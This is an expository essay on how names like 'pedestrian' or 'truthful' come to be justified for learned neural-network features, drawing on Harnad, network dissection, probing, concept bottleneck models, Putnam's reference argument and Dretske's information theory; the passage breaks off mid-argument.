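# Symbol grounding for concept labels attached to learned features

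## The grounding problem and three ways of naming a learned feature

Symbol grounding is the problem of how a symbol comes to stand for something in the world, given that links to other symbols are not enough. Psychologists and philosophers first posed it about minds and computer programs. It arises again for neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence, because the people who build and run them name their internal parts. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output by computing layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. It learns by adjusting the weights that produce them. A single activation (a unit) or a weighted combination of several (a direction) is a learned feature when its value depends on the input. The operator is whoever attaches a name, or label, to such a feature and then relies on it. The operator has some property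 of the world in mind, the intended concept, but the label does not by itself connect the feature to that concept.

The running example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) is a model that decides from a dashboard camera whether a car may proceed, a simplified version of a real driving task named BDD-OIA. Three of the model's units are named "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian". Each outputs a probability, and a hand-written rule turns the probabilities into an action. The car stops exactly when a pedestrian or a red light is present. Suppose that for one frame the units output 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". If the units are independent, the probability of at least one reason to stop is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92, and the car stops. The full BDD-OIA dataset has 21 concepts, four actions and about 16,000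 training frames, according to *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024).

That arithmetic doesn't depend on the words, so an engineer could rename the "pedestrian" unit "unit 3" and the car would drive the same way. The words matter to people, such as someone who reads in a log that the car stopped for a red light, or an engineer who uses a verification tool to prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" unit is on. That proof is about pedestrians only if the unit stands for pedestrians, so we need to know what would make the name true of the unit.

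### Harnad's problem and his cure

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). His target was the theory that a mind is a symbol system and that thinking is symbol manipulation. He defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens (scratches on paper, holes in a tape, events in a computer) with explicit rules for combining them. The rules are also strings of tokens, and they operate only on the tokens' shapes. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, so that a reader can take the tokens to stand for objects and the strings to describe states of affairs. A thermostat is not a symbol system because, although one can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it does not contain that rule as a string whose parts could enter into other rules.

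The problem is that the reader supplies the interpretation. Harnad imagines a person who must learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown string using other unknown strings, so the search never reaches a meaning. The task is very hard but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since cryptologists have done comparable things by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. It looks impossible for someone with no first language, and Harnad argued that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position. The meanings of its symbols are "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like those of the words in a book.

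Harnad thought that defenders of the symbolic theory badly underestimated the difficulty when they proposed connecting the system to the world "in the right way", through cameras and other peripherals, since picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of what a theory of cognition has to explain. His own proposal starts from two abilities, discrimination (judging whether two inputs differ, and by how much) and identification (giving one name to all the members of a category). For discrimination he posited iconic representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the many shapes that a horse casts on the retina. Icons don't work for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Identification needs a categorical representation, which is the output of a detector, usually a learned one, that keeps only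 the features of the icon that reliably separate horses from similar animals such as mules and donkeys. "Horse" is then the name of what the detector picks out. Names grounded in this way can be combined to ground new ones. Someone who can identify horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

Harnad proposed neural networks as the mechanism that learns the detectors. A network receives icons with feedback on their names and adjusts its weights until it can sort the confusable cases it has been given. In his account, a symbol's interpretation belongs to the system itself if the system satisfies the formal definition and can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

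### The operator's question

The driving model comes fairly close to this recipe. Its camera supplies something like icons, a trained network filters them into three named categories, and a rule combines the names. But Harnad asked whether a symbol means anything to the system that uses it, while the car's operator wants to know whether a variable stands for what the operator means by its name. The two questions can have different answers. A smoke alarm with a lamp marked "smoke" satisfies its owner if the lamp lights when there is smoke and stays dark otherwise, though nobody supposes that the lamp means anything to the alarm. Harnad conceded in a note that grounding is strictly a problem for models of cognition, and that an automated dictionary that works does not need symbols with intrinsic meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask Harnad's question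 about language models, which compute over vectors.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) formalize the operator's version in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. They start with a picture of a red sports car that a classifier tags as "positive". A heat map of the influential pixels cannot show whether the classifier responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness, which is why people want explanations in terms of named concepts. Names help only if the reader understands them to mean what the machine's variables represent, so they treat interpretability as communication between a machine and a specific person. For example, "intraepithelial" is useful to a doctor but gibberish to a patient. They don't think annotated data guarantee a shared meaning, since the annotators may have used a familiar name for something other than what this user means by it.

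A system can do well on Harnad's question, whether its symbols mean anything to the system itself, even when the operator's labels for them are wrong. Suppose a car's "pedestrian" unit fires for anything that crosses the lane at walking pace, including dogs and rolling shopping trolleys. The unit picks out a stable category, and its output guides the car sensibly. If the car's symbols mean anything to the car, this one means "slow obstacle", and the operator's label is wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a simpler example with two concepts under Latin names, where "unum" (one) stands for zero and "nulla" (none) stands for one. Every inference still works because the swap is consistent, and an operator who discovers it can exchange the labels. Relabelling the slow-obstacle unit would not help an operator who needs a pedestrian detector, because the model does not contain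 one.

Researchers have long let artificial agents build their own concepts and vocabularies through repeated "language games", a tradition that *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. In one such game, from Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni's *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), a Sender network sees two photographs, one of them the target, and transmits a single symbol. A Receiver network sees the same photographs in random order and must pick the target, and both networks earn a reward if it does. The paper suggested that the symbols came to capture general conceptual properties of the objects in the photographs.

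In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) reran the game with photographs of 463 kinds of object and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. The agents communicated successfully essentially every time. Their internal similarity judgements agreed almost perfectly with each other (a correlation of 0.98) but poorly with those of the image-recognition network that supplied their input (0.33). For example, the agents represented two avocados as very different, but a cabin in a field and a telephone as similar. When the experimenters replaced the photographs with random noise, the agents still found the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version of the game, the Sender and the Receiver saw different photographs of the same kind of object, which should have forced the symbols to stand for concepts. Agents from that version still scored 87% on noise.

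An operator who had labelled one of those symbols "beaver" would have been mistaken. But the experiment is a weaker example of symbols that mean something to the system. When the experimenters swapped which of two noise images was the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The agents were apparently comparing the two inputs, which Harnad would call discrimination without identification. Their symbols were useful and causally linked to the input, but he would probably not have accepted them as names.

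Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Harnad also imagined a community that first applied the word "gold" to fool's gold. He held that the word would still be right for what those people had been trying to pick out, and that they could later find better features for identifying it. With a labelled unit, only the operator has such an aim, and the unit keeps responding to whatever its training made it respond to. How closely those responses match what the operator meant depends partly on how the label was attached, and operators have three main ways of attaching one.

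### Naming a unit after training

The operator can take a finished network, look at the inputs that excite a unit, and name the unit after what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this for image networks. Their method needs a reference set of images in which people have marked, mostly pixel by pixel, the regions that show each of a long list of concepts. It runs every image through the network and records how strongly the unit responds at each location. It then sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of those responses exceed, and marks the part of each image where the response is above it. Call the marked region $M$ and the region that people marked for some concept $L$. The score for that pairing is the intersection over union, added up over the reference images:

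$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The method tries 1,197 concepts in this way. A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept with that score.

That bar is low. If the two regions have the same total area, a score of 0.04 means that about 8% of each lies inside the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units on display reach only about 0.30, and that only a small fraction of units clear 0.04 in the network with the most detectors. But when Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's activations, which preserves all the information in them, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so the match between units and human concepts does not hold for just any direction. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last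 convolutional layer of one network and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the names that people had written.

More than one name can fit a unit even when the match is good. The algorithm labeled one unit "crosswalk", while a human annotator labeled it "horizontal lines". Both names fit the images that activated the unit most strongly, but only "horizontal lines" would fit a window blind. The algorithm also can't assign a name for a concept missing from its reference set.

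In language models, the features to be named usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training the dictionary requires no labels. *DECODE* (2026) puts its typical size at 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect, so a language model names them in a separate step. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) used only 32 features. For each one, GPT-5 received the 15 responses with the highest activations and had to find a characteristic or style that they shared. The common check on such a name is whether it predicts where the feature will be active in other text, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a name that does well on this check may fail when the data change. (A natural language autoencoder replaces the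 dictionary with a description in ordinary English, so it has no dictionary entries to name.) Public directories now distribute labels of this kind, though *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) still describes their reliability as an open concern.

Nothing inside the network ties the name to the unit. For example, Bau and colleagues report a unit that detects table lamps in a network that classifies places. Only an entry in someone's list of labels links that unit to the word "lamp", and deleting the list would not change the network. The evidence for the entry is how the unit behaved on the images that someone looked at.

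### Fitting a probe

With a probe the operator starts from the name and goes looking for something in the network to carry it. Say the name is "truthful". The operator collects statements that are true and statements that are false, runs them all through the trained network without changing it, and records the activations $h$ at some layer. A small classifier then learns to separate the two groups. In the simplest case it outputs

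$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and it is this direction that receives the label.

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys the variants of probing. In research on language, probes often choose among several classes, such as parts of speech. For images, a well-known variant is the concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The method fits a linear classifier to the activations for striped and unstriped images, takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and checks whether a small step in that direction makes the network more likely to output "zebra". An ordinary probe omits this last step, which tests how the network responds to the direction.

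A probe has a firmer physical basis than an entry in a table, because the annotations have shaped the probe's weights. But those weights are separate from the network and play no part in its output, and the annotations have not changed the network's own weights. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network need not use the features on which the probe relies, since the probe may have found only a correlation between the activations and the concept. A probe labelled "truthful" could therefore classify every test statement correctly while the model produced its answers in some other way.

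### Training a bottleneck

The remaining way is to build the names in from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first, $g$, maps an input $x$ to $k$ numbers, one for each named concept. The second, $f$, maps those numbers to the final answer, so that the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

and everything that $f$ receives about the input has to pass through the $k$ named units. For the driving model, $g$ would turn a camera frame into values for "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian", and $f$ would turn those into "stop" or "go". Converting an ordinary network takes little work: one resizes a layer to $k$ units and adds a term to the training objective. The expensive part is the data, because each training example needs concept annotations $c$ in addition to the correct answer $y$. Koh and colleagues had 36,369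 data points from a study of knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a grade for the severity of arthritis, and 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

Training involves two losses, measures of error that the procedure tries to make small. The concept loss $L_C$ compares the output of each named unit with its annotation. The task loss $L_Y$ compares the final prediction with the correct answer. Joint training minimises both together, summed over the training examples:

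$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count in training. As it shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and nothing in training makes its middle units match their names. As it grows without limit, joint training turns into sequential training, in which $g$ learns the concepts first and $f$ then learns to predict the answer from $g$'s outputs. In independent training, $g$ learns from the annotations and $f$ learns from the annotated concepts instead of $g$'s estimates of them, so the two parts are combined only when the model is in use. The knee errors below are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3, and the bird errors are the share of photographs given the wrong species.

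| Training | $g$ learns from | $f$ learns from | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept annotations | true concepts and answers | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | concept annotations | $g$'s outputs and answers | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | annotations and answers | $g$'s outputs and answers | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | answers only | answers only | 0.441 | 17.5% |

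The bottleneck did not hurt task performance on the knee data, but it did on the bird data. The training regimes also differ in how closely a unit matches the concept it is named for. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training aligns units most closely with human meanings but creates a mismatch, since $f$ learns from perfect concepts and then has to work with imperfect ones. Sequential training removes the mismatch. It also keeps the final answers from influencing the concept units, which reduces leakage, the extra information that a unit can carry beyond its concept. Joint training lets the answers reshape the concepts. On the knee data, a joint model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 learned concepts visibly less well aligned with the annotations, although on the bird data the same value gave a concept error as low as that of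 the other regimes. Apparently no setting of $\lambda$ can be safely reused across tasks.

Koh and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the standard networks. The probes had an error of 0.68 on the knee concepts, compared with 0.53 for the bottlenecks, and got about 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3%. On this evidence, an operator who knows in advance which concepts matter does better to train the network on them than to look for them afterwards.

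In a bottleneck, the training signal connects each name to the network. The loss compares column $j$ of the annotation table with unit $j$, and each discrepancy adjusts the weights inside $g$. This connection is much stronger than the other two methods provide, and the final answer depends on it. The word itself still plays no part in training. Swapping the headings of the "red light" and "pedestrian" columns before training would produce the same network with those two names swapped. If the operator drops the concept loss and keeps only a stopping rule and the correct actions, the model can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still act correctly on every training example, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes.

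The concept loss trains the unit to match the annotations, which may differ from what the concept's name suggests. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues smoothed noisy annotations by majority vote. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow was annotated "black wings", whatever its own photograph showed. The unit therefore learns to predict the species' usual wing colour. According to *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), the annotators of the driving dataset BDD-OIA marked a pedestrian as present only when pedestrians were what made the car stop. In one frame, people are crossing the street in plain view, but "pedestrian" is marked absent because the car was already stopping for a red light. A unit that reproduced those annotations perfectly would stay off in front of a crowded crossing whenever the light was red.

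## The view that a label means something only to the people who read it

On the most sceptical view, a label on a learned feature means something only to the people who read it and adds nothing to the network. An early version of this view was a complaint about how programmers name things. In the 1970s, programmers built most artificial intelligence by hand, out of procedures and data structures that they named themselves. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which describe what the programmer hopes a piece of code will do. He called them "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott's remedy was to rename the loop with an arbitrary code, such as G0034, and then try to convince somebody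 that G0034 implements some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine, who summarises the paper in an article with the same title, McDermott admitted that he made such mistakes too. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) notes that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell adopted the phrase for one of the fallacies she finds in current thinking about AI.

### Renaming the parts

One of McDermott's targets was the semantic network, a diagram in which named nodes stand for concepts and named links for relations. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link labelled IS-A from the node HAPPINESS to the node STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second node G1073 doesn't change how the program runs, but it makes the program look much less impressive. Yudkowsky's *Truly Part of You* replaces every name. Someone who reads only G1071(G1072, G1073) can't recover the English names, or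 tell whether the programmer meant happiness, apples or hamburgers.

Suppose an engineer who has never seen the driving model is given it with the names of its three units removed. The stopping rule now contains only G2 and G3. She can work out that G1 has no part in stopping the car, but she cannot tell from the rule which of the other two is the pedestrian, because swapping them leaves the rule unchanged. So far she is no better off than a reader of the scrambled semantic network. But she also has the part of the model that turns camera frames into numbers, so she can feed it pictures of crossings, empty roads and traffic lights and see which unit comes on. After a few hundred frames she would probably write "pedestrian", or something close to it, beside G3. The main difference between McDermott's cases and a trained network is that the node HAPPINESS was not connected to anything like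 a camera.

The sceptic can accept all of this and point out that the word came from the engineer. If the unit also fires for shopping trolleys, and none of her pictures shows one, she will still write "pedestrian". The unit's pattern of responses survives the renaming, and the name is her summary of that pattern. A probe's label is harder to recover than a unit's, because the network has countless directions in its activations and, once the probe's weights are gone, nothing marks the one that somebody called "truthful". To find it again, the engineer would have to fit a new probe to annotated statements.

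Yudkowsky also proposes the harder test of whether a system could regenerate a piece of knowledge after losing it. A program that stores "seven plus six is thirteen" as a bare fact can't recover it until a person types it in again. Someone who has watched a beaver chew a log can recognise the next beaver, whatever it is called. A trained detector falls somewhere between the two. It recognises its cases without the label, but if the operator deletes its weights, it can relearn to do so only from human annotations.

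The philosopher John Searle went further than McDermott and argued that even a camera would not give a computer's symbols meaning. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a manual that matches strings of characters with other strings. The person's replies satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, yet he understands none of them. Searle held that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese either, even with cameras and microphones attached, because their signals reach the person inside as more uninterpreted symbols. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, observes that the claim about the whole room does not follow from the claim about the person in it. He thinks the main argument is simply that computers only manipulate symbols by their form, and that this is not enough for meaning, so a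 computer will not acquire meaning. If that is right, the "pedestrian" unit means nothing to the car, but this need not trouble the operator, just as it need not trouble the owner of a smoke alarm that its signal means nothing to the alarm.

### Meanings brought in from outside

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, tried to specify what a machine would have to do for its symbols to have meanings of their own. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", designers may not build any meanings into the machine at the start, and no one else may supply them later. The machine may have sensors, motors and learning procedures, as long as none of these already contains the meanings it is supposed to acquire. They assessed eight proposed solutions and concluded that all of them broke the condition, including Harnad's, in which neural networks learn to name categories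 of sensory input.

They argue against Harnad using the example of PERC, a robot with a video camera that is supposed to acquire the category "quadruped animal". If its network learns from labelled examples, people have chosen the examples and provided the feedback, so any resulting grounding is "entirely extrinsic". They see the same problem in a network that looks for structure in unlabelled data, because its designers have given it biases about what to look for, and a person has to check afterwards whether the groups it finds make sense.

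Human-annotated training data violates this condition. A concept bottleneck trained on 112 bird attributes gets all 112 meanings from outside, as its builders intended. This is not a defect for operators, who want the machine to use their own concepts. If someone needed a pedestrian detector, a machine that satisfied the condition would instead sort what is on the road into categories that depended on its own history, and she would then have to find out what those categories were. Taddeo and Floridi allow that the strategies they reject may work in real systems.

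One of their questions does apply to the operator, though. If a machine uses its record of one white horse to represent horses in general, how does anyone know that the record stands for horses and not for white things? They ask this to show that the machine would already need the concept "horse", but the operator has to ask it because her training pictures may not be enough to answer it.

Müller doubts that anything could meet the condition. He considers Floridi and Taddeo's later solution, in which a simple wall-following robot associates symbols with the internal states that go with its actions. If the robot has no goals, nothing it does counts as success or failure, and its states mean no more than a sunflower's turning towards the sun. If it has goals, they were either there from the start or came from outside, and the condition seems to exclude both. Müller adds that the condition also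 seems to rule out the way a species develops meaningful signals over generations, since that involves inherited resources. In his view, a symbol has meaning only where there is a right and a wrong way to use it; in the operator's case, she sets that standard herself.

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, is much more optimistic. He calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method, such as a classifier, for deciding whether an object fits the symbol's concept. By that definition, Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, already had grounded symbols. It could follow an instruction to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But Steels concedes that Searle had a point, because Shakey's programmers had themselves worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean. He makes the same objection to learning from labelled examples,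 since people still choose the examples and provide the words, and he did not expect this approach ever to solve the problem.

Steels's own solution uses robots that invent their own words. In one game, two robots walk up to a table of colour samples. The speaker picks a sample, finds a colour category that distinguishes it from the others, and names the category. The hearer looks up the name, applies its own version of the category, and points to a sample. The game succeeds if the speaker agrees that the hearer pointed to the right one. He takes the robots' increasing success as the objective test of whether their symbols are grounded.

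Müller replies that the robots manipulate symbols by their form, as any other computer does, and that the experimenters decided what counts as success. He grants that the robots partly model the function of communication, but adds that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". Rising success also looks like weak evidence because the agents that Bouchacourt and Baroni studied won a similar game almost every time with symbols that apparently stood for no kind of object. Steels's robots do sort colours into explicit categories, so they may not have the same problem, but their success rate alone could not rule it out.

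Steels and his opponents disagree about whether anyone has solved the problem, but they agree that labelled examples carry human meanings into the machine, which is the point that matters to an operator. Steels also describes how speakers adjust after a misunderstanding, which a labelled unit usually doesn't do. If he asks for the wine and you hand him the vinegar, you both learn that the two bottles look alike and change how you tell them apart. A finished network whose "pedestrian" unit missed somebody in a wheelchair last week will miss the same image this week unless someone retrains it.

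### Reshuffling what the words refer to

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we cannot pin down what a label refers to just by saying enough true things with it. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* illustrates this with a toy world of three words and five individuals. A similar world could contain a woman called Ann, a dog called Rex and a shopping trolley, where Ann is the only pedestrian and only Ann and Rex are moving. We can reinterpret the language by shifting everything along one place, so that whatever referred to Ann now refers to Rex, whatever referred to Rex refers to the trolley, and whatever referred to the trolley refers to Ann.

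| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the trolley |
| "the trolley" | the trolley | Ann |
| "is a pedestrian" | true of Ann | true of Rex |
| "is moving" | true of Ann and Rex | true of Rex and the trolley |

"Ann is a pedestrian" is still true, since "Ann" now refers to Rex and "is a pedestrian" is now true of Rex. "The trolley is moving" was false and is still false. "Every pedestrian is moving" remains true as well. To see why this always works, write $r$ for the reshuffling, $a$ for the thing that a name picks out, and $P$ for the set of things that a predicate is true of. The shifted name picks out $r(a)$ and the shifted predicate is true of the set $r(P)$. Since $r$ never sends two things to the same place,

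$$a \in P \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(a) \in r(P).$$

Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "every". The same shift applies to the pairs in relations such as "is behind".

PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains Putnam's examples, in which the word "cat" might apply to cherries. In another version, "cat" refers to cherries in some possible situations and to cats in others, while "A cat is on a mat" remains true in exactly the situations where we would expect it to be. Putnam wanted to discredit metaphysical realism, according to which even a theory that fits every possible observation might be false, by showing that it led to this result. He did not himself believe that words refer this loosely.

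The argument has a narrower use for labels. Azzouni points out that Putnam distinguished theoretical constraints on reference, which are usually a set of sentences with fixed truth values, from operational ones, which tie language to observation. The theoretical constraints can do little by themselves to fix what the words refer to. An operator who writes down rules such as "stop for pedestrians" and "no pedestrian is a traffic light" has supplied constraints of the theoretical kind, and a longer list of rules would only give her more of them. (Reasoning shortcuts, in which a model obeys its rules with the wrong concepts, are a practical relative of this problem.)

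### Measuring the match with the reader

If a label's meaning lies with the reader, the practical question is how closely the unit matches what the reader has in mind. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, describe symbols mainly as tools that agents use to pass knowledge to one another. Marconato and colleagues consider this view compatible with their own account, which makes the match measurable in principle.

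They start with the factors in the world that produce an image, $G_1$ to $G_n$. A machine and a person both receive the image. The machine computes its variables, $M_1$ to $M_k$, while the person sees the image in terms of her own concepts, which are the ones she has names for. Her concepts need not match the factors. For example, a colour-blind person can't distinguish some of the wavelengths in a picture, and most of us judge an apple by its redness without knowing the biology that made it ripe.

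In the simplest case the person's concepts are among the factors, and each can change without affecting the others. Marconato and colleagues then picture her with one knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's variables. When she turns the "pedestrian" knob, a person appears in the scene and everything else stays put. If one variable moves in response, in a way that she can follow, she can give it the name. A set of variables is aligned with her concepts when each of them has the form

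$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big)$$

where $\pi(j)$ says which factor goes with variable $j$, the function $\mu_j$ turns the factor's value into the variable's value, and $N_j$ is random noise. Alignment also sets two requirements. While the matching factor stays fixed, $M_j$ must not change, whatever anyone does to the other factors. And as the matching factor increases, the average value of $M_j$ must either always rise or always fall.

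A "pedestrian" unit would fail the first requirement if it output 0.9 for a woman on a marked crossing and 0.3 for the same woman, in the same pose, where there is no crossing. The pedestrian is the same in both cases, so the change in output must come from the road markings. A test on ordinary photographs could easily miss this, because most of the people in them may be on crossings. The definition involves forcibly changing a factor because two things can occur together throughout a dataset as a result of how it was collected and still be separable in the world.

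The second requirement is easy to meet for a yes-or-no concept. The unit's average output only has to differ between presence and absence, so even a unit that turns off when a pedestrian is present qualifies, since a reader can learn to read it backwards. The requirement is harder to meet for graded concepts. A unit for the distance to the nearest pedestrian may depend only on distance, but if it is high at 5 metres, low at 20 and high again at 50, a reader who sees a high value can't tell whether to brake. Marconato and colleagues prove that the first requirement alone is equivalent to disentanglement, a property that researchers have often linked to interpretability, so by their definition a disentangled variable can still be unreadable.

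Many concepts don't vary independently. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and somebody who knows this would not accept a variable as "temperature" if changing it had no similar effect on the variable for colour. The researchers therefore match whole blocks of variables and allow mixing within a block as long as the person can follow it. A person could probably follow a position given as an angle and a distance, but not a block that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky. The researchers concede that which mixtures people can follow is a psychological question for user studies.

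Alignment also reduces the number of examples needed to name the variables. With $\ell$ yes-or-no concepts and aligned variables, changing each variable once is enough to find every match, so the number of examples grows in proportion to $\ell$. If the variables contain the same information in a scrambled form, matching them to the concepts may take up to $2^\ell$ examples. For the 21 concepts in the full driving dataset, aligned variables need about 21 examples, while scrambled ones may need up to 2,097,152.

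The definition can be hard to apply. In computer-generated scenes, one can change the relevant properties directly, but with street photographs one can only approximate this by editing. An existing score fits a linear model that predicts the concepts from the variables and checks that each variable serves only one concept. A perfect score implies that both requirements hold, but the score can miss a nonlinear match, and Marconato and colleagues know of no measure suited to concepts that affect one another. They also say that alignment does not guarantee understanding, since a reader may be tired or have too much to look at. Alignment also doesn't have to hold for every concept. If a model explains which apples are ripe, its "red" has to match the reader's, but its "blue" may never come up.

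A deeper difficulty is that the definition places the meaning of a label in a person's own concepts, which nobody can compare directly with the machine's variables. In practice, one compares the unit with what the person says about a sample of images, and so relies on annotations again. The definition is still useful for choosing the images, which should be ones in which a single factor has changed.

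Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before it makes sense to align their values. They give the example of a young child who believes that a tall, thin glass contains more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour in equal amounts. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly but disagree about how. A rule such as "never drive at a pedestrian" can fail for the same reason. If the unit labelled "pedestrian" covers only people on marked crossings, the car can satisfy the rule as its software represents it and still hit someone. Rane and colleagues cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a jaywalking pedestrian, and they attribute the death to the system having no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk.

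Rane and colleagues would set the standard by studying people. Research on children could establish what one person may reasonably expect another to know about apples, such as how they look and taste and when to use the word, and developers could hold machines to the same expectations. People and machines would then correct remaining differences through interaction, as people do with each other. They also point out that the usual way of training on human preferences adjusts behaviour, and that we don't know exactly how it changes a system's concepts.

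The paper makes its case with examples and a research programme and reports no measurements. Its claim about order seems too strong if it covers a whole vocabulary. People with noticeably different ideas of an apple can still shop together, and Steels thinks that enough coordination for joint action is the best anyone can hope for. The claim is much more convincing for the few concepts that appear in a safety rule, where a mismatch changes what the rule forbids.

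### What the unit responds to

The main reply to the sceptic is that a trained unit, unlike the token HAPPINESS, is causally connected to its inputs. Light from the street reaches the camera, and a fixed series of computations turns it into the unit's value, whether or not anyone reads the label. This connection limits how freely we can reassign what the labels refer to. Suppose the unit comes on when Ann steps into the road and goes off when she leaves, and Rex has no effect on it. Interpreting "pedestrian" as referring to Rex would then misdescribe the unit, even though the reinterpreted sentences are consistent with each other.

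Putnam answered appeals of this kind by saying that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, and that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted along with the rest. That may be a fair reply to someone who hopes to fix reference by adding sentences about causes. It seems weak against the unit, because the connection works without anyone describing it. If an engineer covers the lens, the outputs change however we interpret "cause". Searle denies only that the connection amounts to understanding, and an operator can do without that understanding.

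But a causal connection does not determine what to call the thing that causes the response. When Ann steps into the road, the unit may be responding to a person, an upright shape, moving legs or the stripes under her feet. Rane and colleagues recall a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and Quine argued that nothing the speaker does would settle which one it means.

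An operator can ignore most of Quine's alternatives. No street will contain a rabbit without undetached rabbit parts, so a detector for one is as good as a detector for the other. But the difference matters when two properties occur together in the training pictures and separately elsewhere. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of its wolf pictures. Its label was causally connected to the world, and anyone who checked it on similar pictures would have found it accurate. To discover the mistake, somebody had to consider a wolf on grass, or snow with no wolf in it.

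## The view that a label is earned by tracking its concept

The wolf classifier was connected to the world but not reliably to wolves, which suggests requiring a reliable connection between a feature and the concept it is named after. On this view, the label "pedestrian" is justified if the feature's value reliably indicates whether a pedestrian is there, just as the word "fuel" on a gauge is justified if the needle follows the level in the tank. Most tests of labelled features rely on some version of this view, since they measure how closely the feature tracks the concept.

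### Dretske's account of information

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the view its best-known foundation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He treated information as an objective relation between one state of affairs and another. The rings of a tree carried information about its age long before there were people to count them. In his definition, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

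$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For the driving model, $r$ is the unit's being on, $s$ is the scene, and $F$ is the property of containing a pedestrian.

Dretske had reasons for a requirement as strict as certainty. If a probability of 0.95 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a pedestrian is present and the information that it is raining without carrying the information that both are true. Information would also be lost in transmission. If each link in a chain is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, fewer than half of the messages get through fourteen links intact. Dretske softened the requirement by letting stable background conditions count as fixed. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank as long as its wiring is sound,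 even though a broken wire could make the needle stick.

No trained unit is likely to reach certainty on open roads, so people who apply the idea to networks settle for a high probability. They then have to say which probability they mean. Suppose a "pedestrian" unit comes on in 95% of the frames that contain a pedestrian and in 5% of those that don't. In a test set where half the frames contain one, 95% of its alarms are right. On a country road where one frame in a hundred contains one, the figure drops to 16%:

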